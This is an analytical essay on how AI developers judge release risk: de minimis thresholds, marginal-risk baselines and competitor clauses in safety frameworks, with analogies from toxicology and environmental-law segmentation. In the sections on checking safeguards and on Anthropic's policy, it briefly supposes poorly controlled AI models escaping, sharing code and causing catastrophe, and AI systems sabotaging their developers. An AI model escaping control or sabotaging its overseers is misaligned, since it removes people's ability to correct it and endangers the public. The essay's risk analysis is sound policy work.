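Discounting small risks has another problem, which doesn't depend on how the risks are divided. Two paints for a playground cost the same and are equally good, except that one carries a minute risk of cancer. Lundgren and Stefánsson point out that someone who treats the risk as zero has no reason to prefer the safer paint. In Barrington's version, a clinician who ignores risks below 1 in 500,000 treats a vaccine dose with a 1 in a million chance of killing the patient as equally good as one with a 1 in 100 million chance. By the same reasoning, a developer whose release is below the line would have no reason to add a free safeguard.

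Defenders of discounting can let tiny risks break ties. That solves the paint case, but Kosonen constructs a pair of gambles where it fails. They are identical except that in one unlikely case the better gamble pays $100 and the other pays $10. The discounter prefers the worse gamble, because the improvement moves some probability from the $10 outcome, which is likely enough to count, to the $100 outcome, which is rare enough to ignore.

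Screening is less vulnerable here, because a regulator who doesn't look for small risks can still act on one that is known and cheap to remove.

### Attempts to repair the line

Barrington uses another missile test to argue against lowering the line whenever someone describes the risk more finely. The chance of a malfunction is just under 3 in 1,000, so the commander may fire. Suppose a successful test also wins him one of a thousand different prizes. Each successful outcome then has a chance of about 1 in 1,000, so he would ignore those too and have nothing left to consider. If he lowers the line to make the prizes count, the malfunction counts again, and he may no longer fire, even though the only change is that success has become more attractive.

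Another approach, which Kosonen calls tail discounting, is to rank all the outcomes from best to worst and ignore a sliver of probability at each end. Dividing the hundred weeks more finely then makes no difference. But someone can lead a tail discounter through a series of trades that ends with the discounter paying for something they could have kept for free. Tail discounting also seems poorly suited to catastrophes, because they sit at the bad end of the ranking. A toy release with a 1 in 100,000 chance of the worst possible outcome would still pass.

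Martin Smith draws the line by abnormality instead of probability, meaning how much special explanation an outcome would need. His example is a house with a 1 in 20,000 chance of each of two kinds of asbestos. If the line is a probability of 1 in 15,000, the owner may ignore either kind but not asbestos in general, because the two chances together exceed the line. Abnormality doesn't add up this way, so the conflict disappears. But Lundgren and Stefánsson reply in *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?* (2023) that abnormal outcomes can be both likely and severe. Extreme levels of radon, for example, are more abnormal than ordinary levels and more dangerous. An AI catastrophe would surely need a special explanation, so Smith's line might let developers ignore the risk of one even if it were fairly probable.

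Barrington suggests judging the whole act. An agent first rules out any act that is too likely to violate a duty, then picks the best of the rest, counting every remaining risk in full. In one of his examples, a killing has a value of −10 million and the agent rules out acts with an expected value below −1,000, which amounts to a limit of 1 in 10,000 for killing one person. This rule would stop the hundred-week run, and free safeguards would count. The drawback is that whether one risk is acceptable depends on the others. If the limit is 5 per cent, the agent may take an option that adds a 4 per cent chance of killing someone, but not if every option already carries a separate 2 per cent chance of doing so. Barrington thinks people with absolute duties should accept this, and anyone who wants to limit total risk has to accept something similar.

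People can also stay below a de minimis line by splitting one act into several. Hiller imagines a driver who crosses the United States by going from each town to the next, with each leg short enough that its risk falls below the line. Applying the line to the whole policy would count the risk of the full trip, but somebody has to decide how far a policy extends. In the toy case, one developer's releases carry a risk of 1 in 25,000 over a year, which is below the line, and 1 in 2,500 over a decade, which is above it. Lawyers face the same problem when a company divides a project to avoid scrutiny.

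The philosopher Yoav Isaacs raised a difficulty for people who discount small probabilities when they face a series of choices. According to Kosonen, Monton and N. J. J. Smith answered that a person should evaluate similar choices together and stop discounting if the combined probability is above the line. A hypothetical developer would then have to count the 0.2 per cent risk from the 200 releases it makes over its lifetime. But this assumes that the developer can commit to later choices, and companies don't have a natural lifespan. One that expects to close after two years makes eight releases and stays under the line. A hundred companies that make nine releases each would also stay under it, with a combined risk of about 0.9 per cent.

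That leaves everyone who acts alike. Kosonen's example is an asteroid on course for Earth and many defence systems, each with a tiny chance of stopping it. If every operator ignores that chance and saves the small cost of trying, the asteroid hits, although together they would probably have stopped it. So she argues that anyone who discounts must consider whether the group has a non-negligible chance of making a difference. Small benefits then count as well. By her conservative figures, a $10,000 donation to AI safety lowers the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 10 billion, while $1 billion from many donors lowers it by 1 in 100,000. (Even that is below Buffon's line, so the choice of number still matters.)

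Kosonen acknowledges several difficulties. It's unclear who belongs to the group, how similar their choices have to be, or how anyone could know how many such choices other people face. If the group is large enough, one may never be able to discount at all. What a person ought to do would also depend on distant strangers, which conflicts with separability, the principle that one can compare options without considering parts of the world they don't affect. Barrington argues that separability also conflicts with the view that enough of an important good, such as great lives, outweighs any amount of a trivial one, so this objection is less of a problem for people who already hold that view.

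Counting everyone doesn't always produce a large total, either. If a billion people meet the same mugger, the chance that he has magical powers is no greater than if one person meets him. Likewise, if the toy releases all share one possible flaw, the chance that the flaw exists is no greater for all of them than for one, so a line at 1 in 10,000 would let them all through.

As the unit grows from an act to a policy, a lifetime and a whole population, the line becomes harder to evade but less useful, because somebody has to estimate the total first, which is much of the work the line was supposed to save. Lundgren and Stefánsson seem to have the stronger argument about discounting. Screening can still work in a modest form if one body roughly estimates the total and gives everyone else a line low enough to keep that total acceptable, much as radiation regulators do when they exempt small sources.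 That body would have to revise the line as the number of contributors grows.

### Eight chemicals below their no-effect levels

Toxicologists have run an experiment in which every contribution was below a line. In *Something from "nothing"*, Silva, Rajapakse and Kortenkamp (2002) tested eight chemicals that weakly imitate the hormone oestrogen, including bisphenol A and genistein, on yeast engineered to respond to oestrogens. They combined all eight, each well below both its highest tested concentration with no detectable effect and the concentration that produces 1 per cent of the maximum effect. They set the proportions by potency so that no single chemical could account for the result.

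The mixture had a substantial effect, clearly larger than two methods predicted. One method adds the separate effects. The other, called independent action, applies the compounding formula from the toy case to effects instead of probabilities. If each chemical had been at its 1 per cent level, the first method would have predicted 8 per cent and the second 7.7 per cent. The real concentrations were lower, so both predictions were lower too.

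The method that worked, concentration addition, adds doses instead of effects, after adjusting for potency. Eight chemicals, each at an eighth of the dose needed for a given effect, together act like one full dose. An eighth of a dose can produce much less than an eighth of the effect, because the response to a low dose is often almost flat. (The fourth method, toxicity equivalency factors, is an application of the same idea and also worked.)

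This mattered because people had used the low potency of such chemicals to suggest that the risk from each was negligible, as *Combining Xenoestrogens at Levels below Individual No-Observed-Effect Concentrations Dramatically Enhances Steroid Hormone Action* (Rajapakse, Silva and Kortenkamp, 2002) explains. The finding also held beyond this one yeast test. Kortenkamp's *Ten Years of Mixing Cocktails* reports that by 2006 there was good evidence that adding doses predicts the joint effects of hormone-disrupting chemicals of the same category, for a variety of outcomes.

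The parallel with AI is limited because the chemicals' joint effect was larger than the sum of their separate effects, whereas the chance of at least one catastrophe can't be larger than the sum of the separate chances. AI releases would behave like the mixture only if they made one another more dangerous, for example if someone could combine the abilities of two models that were harmless separately. That is plausible, but the yeast results are not evidence for it.

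The experimenters could also measure the joint effect directly and repeat the test. In the toy case, there is a 99% chance that all 1,000 releases go well, so a clean record would be weak evidence that the line was low enough.

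## Judging a new model against the risk that already exists

Developers more often judge a new model by its marginal risk than by a fixed de minimis line. Marginal risk is the risk the model adds to what people can already do without it, so how large it looks depends on the baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a study for GovAI by Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), gives four examples of baselines: human performance on the same task, the state of the world at an earlier date, the developer's own previous model, and a competitor's model.

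### One series of models, several baselines

Suppose the chance that somebody causes a catastrophe with the technology of 2023 is 100 in a million per year. (These numbers are invented too.) Three developers then take turns releasing models, one every three months for three years. An attacker always picks the most dangerous model available, so the newest one determines the yearly risk, and each new one raises it by 80 in a million. All three developers follow a rule that a new model may add at most 100 in a million to the yearly risk.

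| Newest technology | Yearly risk (per million) | Added since the previous release | Added since 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 level | 100 | – | – |
| 1st model | 180 | 80 | 80 |
| 2nd model | 260 | 80 | 160 |
| 4th model | 420 | 80 | 320 |
| 8th model | 740 | 80 | 640 |
| 12th model | 1,060 | 80 | 960 |

Every model passes if its developer compares it with the latest rival, but only the first passes if the comparison is with the level of risk in 2023. By the end of the three years, the yearly risk is more than ten times that level. The cumulative risk over the period is about 0.19 per cent, compared with 0.03 per cent if nobody had released anything. Developers could also compare each model with their own previous one. The twelfth model comes from the same developer as the ninth, and it fails that comparison because it adds 240 in a million.

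Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, call the 2023 kind of baseline "pre-AI" and one that includes the most dangerous models already available "post-AI". They found developers' policies inconsistent about which baseline they use, so a reader who learns that a model adds little risk may not know which baseline it was compared with. They worry that as developers shift towards post-AI baselines, each model will look safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable. They want developers to name the baseline, be more open about what drives the risk, and be ready to reduce the total by the time it gets too high. The last matters most, because naming the baseline would change nothing in the second column of the example.

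This is the "risk creep" that the Frontier Model Forum warns about, except that the Forum describes small increases that compound, which is worse than the steady climb in the table. If each model is allowed to be a tenth riskier than the one before, the risk can roughly triple over twelve releases and grow almost tenfold over twenty-four. The Forum also notes that an irresponsible developer can shift the baseline for everybody. Suppose a fourth company ignores the rule and releases a model that raises the yearly risk to 2,000 in a million. Any of the other three could then release a model that raises it to 2,100 and still comply with the rule.

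The AI researcher David Krueger objects that the same total increase in risk can pass a test of this kind if it is divided into smaller steps or among more developers. A developer that went straight from the 2023 level to that of the twelfth model would add 960 in a million to the risk and fail, but it could pass by releasing ten models that each add 96. Extra developers have the same effect without anyone intending it. If only one of the three companies existed and released a model every nine months at the same pace of progress, each release would add 240 and fail. With two rivals releasing models in between, the same progress comes in steps of 80, and each release passes.

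### Why developers don't simply keep the 2023 baseline

A fixed baseline also has problems. By 2026, a search engine might lead people to dangerous information that nobody could easily find in 2023. Measured against a 2023 baseline, a model that repeats this information would appear to add risk, even though it doesn't make an attacker more capable. The Frontier Model Forum makes this point about threats that change for reasons unrelated to AI. It also argues that a developer that keeps an old baseline could fall behind others that proceed with weaker safeguards, and that developers can't sustain such a standard unless the whole industry or several governments adopt it.

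Marginal risk is also easier to measure, because a tester can give two models the same tasks and see which helps more without estimating how dangerous either is overall. Williams and colleagues consider marginal risk a sensible measure in general, and object mainly to using a competitor's model as the baseline.

That baseline is unusual in other fields. European transport regulators use a principle called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", which requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. That baseline also moves, but it can't rise, because no new system may add risk. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. The nearest parallel they offer is virus research, where a laboratory that starts work on a virus others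 already study may add relatively little risk, though such work is strictly regulated.

A developer can also use one baseline to decide whether a model needs special safeguards and another to decide how strong they must be. Some baselines for the first decision stay fixed. OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical threats refers to the tools of 2021, and Anthropic defines one of its thresholds for new weapons relative to a world with only the best models of 2023. Developers consider competitors mostly when making the second decision.

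### Developers' clauses on their competitors

GovAI counted thirteen organisations that had published safety frameworks by October 2025. METR later counted twelve companies, apparently because it did not include the Shanghai AI Lab. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the frameworks refer, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models.

OpenAI's clause is the most explicit. It was new in the second version of the company's Preparedness Framework, in April 2025, and has a section to itself, headed "marginal risk". It applies if another developer produces a system with "High" or "Critical" capability without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. As OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains, High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability could open new ones. OpenAI may then lower the safeguards that it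 requires for the same kind of capability, but only if it does all of the following:

- It rigorously confirms that the other developer has done this.
- It judges that the change would not "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm".
- It announces publicly that it is making the change.
- It keeps its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to back this up.

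The last condition is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, and it does limit one, because OpenAI can't use the clause to become the least careful developer. But OpenAI could still become only slightly more careful than the least careful one, and so could other companies if they had the same clause. The condition about overall risk doesn't prevent a gradual rise in risk either, if each adjustment is measured from the level left by the previous ones.

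OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reports changes to monitoring, earlier safeguards during development and more computing power for studying how models reason, but it remains unclear whether the clause on competitors will stay. OpenAI was still applying the April 2025 framework on 1 September, when it placed its model Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity in *Path to Astra*.

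Under its first policy, in 2023, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor whose recklessness was about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with government authorities. In October 2024 it broadened the exception. Anthropic said it might lower its own safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world. It reasoned that the extra risk attributable to Anthropic would be small. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own models, and put significant effort into persuading the US government to act. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Anthropic also promised to remain more cautious than the other developer. The broader exception lasted until Anthropic rewrote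 the policy in February 2026.

Google DeepMind said in February 2025 that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September 2025, but the new version still allows weaker protection against theft for a model if its capabilities don't differ meaningfully from those of public models with weaker security. Microsoft considers how much a model adds to currently available tools, including models anyone can download. Amazon asks whether a model gives "material uplift" beyond public research and existing tools, which may or may not include other companies' models.

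Meta's framework of February 2025 goes furthest in principle. A model reaches the framework's "critical" threshold only if a given threat scenario would not occur without "this particular model". Read literally, this means that if two developers release equally dangerous models on the same day, neither is critical, because an attacker could use the other. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies the test in practice.

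According to Williams and colleagues, the European Code of Practice for general-purpose AI seems to let developers compare their security measures with the risk from openly available models, but is less clear about whether they can do the same for other safeguards.

### Checking that weaker safeguards add no risk

OpenAI and the old Anthropic policy both justified weaker safeguards by claiming that these would add little to the total risk. Williams and colleagues divide checking this claim into three steps, but none of the frameworks explains how a developer would carry them out.

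The developer must first establish that the rival's model has the dangerous capability. If it overestimates that model, it will lower its safeguards without good reason. Companies' public claims may be incomplete or exaggerated, and their tests may not be comparable, although developers have sometimes tested each other's models. Even judging one's own model is hard. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025 with stricter protections, it had not yet determined whether the model needed them.

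Judging a new model against the existing risk has not become easier. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive non-public data from the company, but concluded only that it was "plausible" that Anthropic's models of mid-July had crossed an early-warning threshold for speeding up AI research. A competitor assessing those models would have had far less information.

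The next step is to compare safeguards. A developer risks underestimating its rival's because companies keep some measures secret, and others can't be seen in a model's behaviour. Two developers may also use quite different techniques that work equally well. Williams and colleagues add that companies seem to lack rigorous ways of measuring how well their own safeguards work, so they probably can't rank anyone else's.

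Finally, the developer has to show that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the total risk. Nobody has defined "meaningfully", and whether the claim can be true depends on the kind of risk.

The claim is most plausible for misuse. If a terrorist can already get help with a biological weapon from one model, a second model that gives the same help may change little. But this assumes that the terrorist knows about the first model and can easily switch to it, and Williams and colleagues question both assumptions. People may not know which model is most dangerous and may use the best-known one. They may also find it difficult to run a model on their own computers and much easier to use a commercial chatbot. The argument also assumes that the two models are no more useful together than either is alone. Williams and colleagues consider this unlikely, since one may be strong where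 the other is weak.

Suppose only half of would-be attackers know of an unprotected model and can use it, and the rest would rely on a popular one. Removing the popular model's safeguards would then roughly double the number of attackers who get help, even though the two models are equally capable. The developer's claim would be wrong even if the first two steps were correct.

The number of users matters for accidents. If a chatbot sometimes gives dangerous medical advice, a second chatbot with the same fault exposes more people to it, even though the fault already exists elsewhere.

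The claim is weakest for loss of control. Small independent risks nearly add up, so a second poorly controlled model would almost double the chance that one escapes and causes a catastrophe. Escaped models might also share code or make each other's behaviour worse, which would raise the total risk further.

All three steps also rely on a company to judge its rival, and the company would save money by finding that rival careless. Williams and colleagues warn that competitive pressure and a tendency to overrate one's own safety measures could push the errors in the same direction. They argue that even with perfect measurements, standards could fall suddenly after one company defects, or so gradually that nobody notices. They conclude that comparison with competitors should not become accepted practice without much more analysis and public discussion.

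### What Anthropic's policy now requires

When Anthropic gave up its promise on absolute risk in February 2026, it separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. The gap between the two varies by risk. For models that could help people with basic technical training produce known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic expects to keep meeting the industry-wide standard on its own, but doesn't guarantee it. It expects the same for the risk of sabotage by its AI systems.

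The gap is much wider for AI that automates research, including research on AI. Anthropic recommends that any developer of such a system make a strong argument that not even a team backed by a leading state could use or steal it to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to do ambitious security research, log all critical development work, systematically test how its models behave, and produce reports that at least one outside expert reviews. It also says that it can't guarantee the safety of AI this advanced by acting alone.

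Version 3.4 of the policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026, has special rules for arguments from marginal risk. Anthropic defines these as arguments that its own systems pose relatively less risk once one considers the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". If it finds that AI systems like its own are imposing a high absolute risk across the industry, and it justifies going ahead partly by such an argument, it has to publish four further things:

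- how its capabilities and safeguards compare with those of its competitors
- how the comparison affected its assessment of the risk
- what benefits it sees in keeping its models or advancing further
- what it has done to inform the public and encourage regulation

If the argument plays a major role in the decision, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help choose the board, must explicitly approve the report. Otherwise, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy decide, then inform the board and the trust.

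These rules make it harder to use a marginal argument quietly. Anthropic also promises to say when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if its share of the total is small. Its risk reports, due every three to six months, cover all its publicly available models at once, and Anthropic describes them as quantifying risk across those models. This makes it possible to notice gradual increases in risk, at least within one company. But the policy sets no level at which the total becomes too high to proceed, and Anthropic itself decides whether the risk is high enough for the special rules to apply.

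The policy commits Anthropic to delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold for automated research. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If there is strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument, Anthropic will wait until its own safety measures are at least as good. Neither commitment applies when a careless competitor is close behind. In other cases, Anthropic says only that it would strongly consider pausing.

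*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic declared on 10 November 2026, in a filing for its stock-market listing, that it had met the threshold. Anthropic based this on the models it expects and its overall rate of progress, not on its current models. The policy counts an expected doubling in the pace of AI progress as well as an observed one. The day before, Anthropic had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, but called that judgement uncertain.

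This doesn't mean that Anthropic has relied on a marginal argument. METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, and a developer that can show low absolute risk doesn't need to point to its competitors. But the part of the policy where Anthropic's plan differs most from its recommendations is now the relevant one. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish promised in early November to publish an account of where the company stands against its policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

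### Whether a lone pause would make things worse

Anthropic made the change mainly because it feared that if one developer paused alone, the least careful developers would set the pace. The developer that paused would also lose the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defends the change on similar grounds. The company acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen, but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

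Whether a pause would backfire depends on how much safer the developer is than its rivals. Suppose a careful developer poses a yearly risk of 10 in a million, two rivals pose 50 in a million each, and the risks are separate and add up. If the careful developer stops and nothing else changes, the total falls from 110 to 100. But its customers and researchers may move to the rivals, and everyone may have less safety research to draw on. If this raises the rivals' risk by more than a tenth, the pause increases the total risk. If the first developer also posed a risk of 50, the rivals' risk would have to rise by more than half for the pause to increase the total.

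So the argument is good for a developer that is far safer than its rivals but poor for an average one. Both kinds of developer are likely to believe they are safer than their rivals. Outside reviewers could help if they can compare several companies.

Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that building AI is not like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the chance depends on how developers train, test and protect their models. That is true, and it gives a careful developer a reason to think its presence matters. It also means that the rivals' 50 in a million isn't fixed, so there are options besides pausing alone and carrying on, such as common rules that could lower all three numbers.

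The case against a unilateral pause also doesn't automatically justify weaker safeguards. A developer can usually keep competing while keeping the protections it already has. To justify removing them, it would have to say that they take too much time or money, a reason that Williams and colleagues didn't find stated in any of the frameworks. A developer has to choose between pausing and continuing without adequate safeguards only where those safeguards don't exist yet. Anthropic fears this could happen with automated research.

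### When one developer's share really is small

A developer may reply that its marginal share is small because the harm is overdetermined, not because of a clever choice of baseline. This can be true. In the series of twelve models, suppose the last developer withholds its model and a rival releases an equivalent one three months later. The yearly risk is 80 in a million lower for those three months, so the developer has prevented a risk of 20 in a million. If the rival's model is already out, withholding prevents nothing. Similarly, in the earlier example of three dangerous developers, the third developer's departure barely reduced a total risk that was already very high.

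These figures are the right ones for predicting what one developer's restraint would achieve, but they don't make a yearly risk of 1,060 in a million acceptable. The reply also depends on one model being able to substitute for another, which is true for an attacker who needs only one model but not for models that might each escape by themselves.

Some courts have rejected this reply even where the facts support it. Williams and colleagues imagine a man who works at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's operator can truthfully say that he would have become ill anyway, but in some jurisdictions each would still be liable for failing to protect him. Williams and colleagues think AI developers could face similar claims, especially a company that recognised a danger, installed safeguards and later weakened them because a competitor had none.

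Anthropic's definition depends heavily on the word "unavoidably". The risk from other companies' models is unavoidable for Anthropic in the sense that it can't stop those companies. But each of them could avoid its own part of that risk, and each can likewise call Anthropic's part unavoidable.

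## Splitting one project into small parts

Suppose a country requires a full environmental study for any project that clears more than 100 hectares of forest. A company wants to build a pipeline that would clear 160. If it applies for permission in four stages of 40 hectares each, it never has to do the study. Lawyers call this segmentation, and courts have spent about fifty years working out when to stop it.

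Environmental law has two rules for this purpose. Under the rule against segmentation, an agency must assess connected parts as one project, so the four stages count as 160 hectares. In a cumulative-impact assessment, the agency accepts the company's description of the project but adds its effects to those of other past, present and foreseeable projects, whoever runs them. If an unrelated quarry has already cleared 70 hectares of the same forest, a single 40-hectare stage brings the total loss to 110 hectares.

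The first rule is a practical answer to the philosophers' complaint that anyone can describe a large risk as many small ones, as an AI developer could do with its own series of updates. The second is for cases where the parts really are separate, such as the models of competing developers.

### The American tests

The National Environmental Policy Act of 1970 (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects that they build, fund or permit. An agency usually starts with a short assessment. If it finds significant effects, it must write a much longer environmental impact statement. The Act is purely procedural, so an agency that has studied the damage properly may still approve the project.

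In *Kleppe v. Sierra Club* (1976), environmental groups wanted one impact statement for coal development across the Northern Great Plains. The Supreme Court refused to require one because nobody had proposed a plan for the whole region, only particular mines and leases. But it held that an agency must consider proposals together if they are pending before it at the same time and will have cumulative or synergistic effects on a region. Two years later the Council on Environmental Quality, an office in the White House, issued regulations specifying which actions belong in one impact statement. Actions are "connected" if one triggers another, if one can't proceed without another, or if they are interdependent parts of a larger action that justifies them.

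*Thomas v. Peterson* (1985) is a simple example. The Forest Service planned a road into a national forest in Idaho so that loggers could reach the timber. It assessed the road, found no significant environmental effect, and left the timber sales for later. A federal appeals court held that it had to assess the road and the sales together, because the loggers needed the road and nobody would have built it without the logging. The Forest Service argued that the sales were still too uncertain to study. The court answered that sales certain enough to justify building the road were certain enough to assess along with it.

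The D.C. Circuit's *Delaware Riverkeeper Network v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2014) gives the fullest treatment of this kind of splitting. Between 2010 and 2013, a gas company laid almost 200 miles of larger pipe alongside an old line through Pennsylvania and New Jersey, and divided the work into four projects. The Commission assessed the third, about 40 miles long, by itself and found no significant impact. At the time, the first project was under construction and the Commission had the company's applications for the other two pending. The environmental groups that sued claimed that the third project had cleared 265 acres of forest and that the four together had permanently deforested 628 acres.

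The court examined three features of the project:

- **Logical end points.** The Commission argued that one end point was no more logical than another. The court replied that on this reasoning it could have approved the pipeline in one-foot sections.
- **Independent utility.** The Commission pointed out that customers had signed contracts for the third project's extra capacity. But all the gas flowed through every section, and the third project was cheap only because of the first. Its 40 miles of pipe added 636,000 dekatherms of gas a day, compared with 350,000 from the first project's 130 miles. A company with enough contracts could also have justified hundred-yard sections.
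- **Timing.** If the company had finished the first project ten years earlier, the court would have been readier to treat the later one as separate. The company said that it hadn't planned the whole upgrade from the start. The court thought this might be true but didn't excuse the Commission, which could see the connections by the time it reviewed the third project.

These tests don't require an agency to combine projects just because they are related. In a 1987 subway case, the city had given up a larger plan and kept a short line that was useful by itself, and the court let the agency assess that line alone. In another case that year, about a highway near Washington, the court reasoned that each stretch of a road network makes the others more useful, and that if this were enough to require assessing them together, no road could count as a separate project.

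The Commission's analysis of cumulative impact was also inadequate. According to the D.C. Circuit, a proper analysis identifies the affected area, the project's own effects there, other past, present and foreseeable projects, the effects of those projects, and the overall impact if all these effects accumulate. The Commission had written that the other projects were "not expected to significantly contribute", without explaining why. One of the three judges would have decided the case on this ground alone. Several of the projects were already complete, so she thought the segmentation ruling could achieve nothing beyond a better cumulative analysis. Her point is fair, since the law demands only a study and the trees may be gone by the time a court catches the segmentation.

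JD Supra's *Timing Is Almost Everything* reports that after the ruling, the Commission began to ask how far along a company's other proposals were and how independent the projects were of one another.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The Supreme Court then had an opportunity to narrow all this in a case about an 88-mile railway in Utah. The line would carry crude oil from the Uinta Basin towards refineries on the Gulf Coast. The federal board that approves railways wrote an impact statement of more than 3,600 pages, but it didn't fully analyse the extra drilling at one end or the extra refining at the other. The D.C. Circuit found this unlawful. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), all eight justices who took part voted to reverse, three of them for narrower reasons.

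Much of the majority opinion is about delay. The board had approved the railway in December 2021, but construction had not begun more than three years later. The justices complained that lawsuits had led nervous agencies to write longer and longer statements, and that opponents had used the Act to obstruct even wind and solar farms.

They also worried that an agency required to study everything its decision might foreseeably bring about could always have studied more. For example, a new airport may lead to a new stretch of highway, and a housing development to a subway stop.

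They answered by limiting what legally counts as a cause. An agency need not assess the effects of projects "separate in time or place", even if those effects are foreseeable and would not happen without its decision. This applies especially where other agencies regulate those projects. The railway board has no power over oil wells or refineries, so it is not legally a cause of their effects.

The objections to delay and unlimited scope are serious, but the causal link in this case was not remote. The railway's purpose was to move oil, and the board had itself forecast how many wells might follow. Much of the argument seems to rest on the limit on the board's authority. Paterson (2026), in *After Cumulative Effects*, calls the result "jurisdictional segmentation" because the division of powers between agencies already splits the project, so an agency no longer needs to. Legal Planet's *A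 Critical Analysis of the Seven Counties Opinion* (2025) calls the opinion "remarkably atextual" and driven by policy.

The rule against segmentation survives but is weaker. The Supreme Court accepted that some projects are so interrelated, and so close in time and place, that they may be one project. Its example was a ski resort and a neighboring housing development built at the same time. But where the boundary is unclear, judges must now accept any reasonable line the agency draws, and even a faulty environmental impact statement doesn't automatically cancel the approval. The pipeline case would still be strong, since a single commission had authority over all four parts and offered no reason for dividing them. JD Supra advised agencies and companies to keep watching for such challenges. The ruling weakens the review of cumulative impacts more, because the other contributors are usually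 separate projects.

After President Trump revoked the 1977 order on which the Council on Environmental Quality had based its authority, the Council removed all its NEPA rules, including the regulations behind the tests, with effect from 11 April 2025. It confirmed the removal in January 2026 in its *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026). Each agency now follows its own procedures. Most of the new procedures contain no instruction to consider cumulative effects, according to Mondaq's *Federal Agencies Issue New NEPA Procedures in Response to Executive Order 14154*. Agencies may still consider them. Harvard EELP, an environmental law programme, records that in June 2026 the Council also withdrew 18 older guidance documents, some dating from the 1970s.

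Congress has gone further. On 19 November 2026, the Senate voted 62 to 33 for a bill to speed up permits, as CBS News' *Senate passes bipartisan permitting reform bill designed to boost energy projects* reports. The House passed it within two weeks and sent it to the president. According to Mint's *What’s in the Landmark Permitting Bill Heading to Trump’s Desk*, the bill gives opponents 150 days to sue instead of six years, and bars courts from cancelling permits on NEPA grounds. It also exempts capacity upgrades to existing interstate gas pipelines from review. That exemption would seem to cover the project in the 2014 case, whether it was proposed whole or in parts.

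### Salami slicing in Europe

European lawyers call the same trick "salami slicing". The European Union's directive on environmental impact assessment lets member states set size thresholds for many kinds of project. Ireland required an assessment for peat extraction only above 50 hectares. In *Commission v Ireland* (C-392/96, decided in 1999), the European Court of Justice held that Ireland had exceeded its discretion. A threshold based on size alone misses small sites that matter because their habitat is rare. The court also objected that such a threshold could exempt every project of a certain type, even if together they did significant harm. This had happened in Ireland, which didn't deny that no peat project had ever been assessed. Meanwhile, machines had made small-scale cutting far more intensive, and the bogs kept shrinking.

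Nobody had to cheat for this to happen. The Irish peat cutters were separate operators on separate land, each below the threshold. In *Ecologistas en Acción* (C-142/07, decided in 2008), by contrast, a single city, Madrid, had divided the overhaul of its inner ring road into separately approved projects. The court held that a public body can't avoid the directive by splitting a project, and that national courts must check whether the parts need assessing as a whole.

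The Habitats Directive, which protects a network of natural sites, is stricter than either NEPA or the directive on impact assessment. If a plan or project is likely to affect a protected site significantly, "either individually or in combination with other plans or projects", the authority must assess it. The authority may then approve it only after making sure, beyond reasonable scientific doubt, that it won't harm the integrity of the site. A project that fails this test can still go ahead if it serves an overriding public interest and has no alternative, provided the state compensates for the damage. A bad result in the combined assessment can therefore stop a project, whereas an American agency only has to record the result.

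### Two lines that didn't hold

A strict test of combined effects leaves little room for a de minimis line on each contributor, as two cases about air pollution show.

Ashdown Forest, in the south of England, has heathland that nitrogen from car exhausts can damage. Planners used a rule of thumb that a plan needed no closer look if it added fewer than 1,000 vehicles a day to a nearby road, which corresponded to about 1 per cent of the pollution the heath could tolerate. A joint housing plan by Lewes District Council and the South Downs National Park Authority would add about 190 vehicles a day, and a plan by the neighbouring district of Wealden would add about 950. Together they would exceed the threshold, at about 1,140, but Natural England, the government's adviser on conservation, had advised that the authorities could disregard each plan because it was below the threshold on its own.

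Wealden challenged the joint plan. In 2017 the High Court found the advice plainly wrong and quashed part of the plan. The judge did not reject the figure of 1,000 vehicles, but the authorities were wrong to compare it with one plan at a time, because the Habitats Directive required them to consider the plans in combination.

The Dutch government tried something more ambitious. From 2015 its nitrogen programme estimated how much pollution protected sites could take and how far it would fall in future, then shared out part of the expected fall among farms, roads and factories in advance. Very small contributors needed no permit:

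| Nitrogen added to a site, per hectare per year | What the programme required |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.05 moles | Nothing |
| 0.05 to 1 mole | In most cases, only a notification |
| Above 1 mole | A permit |

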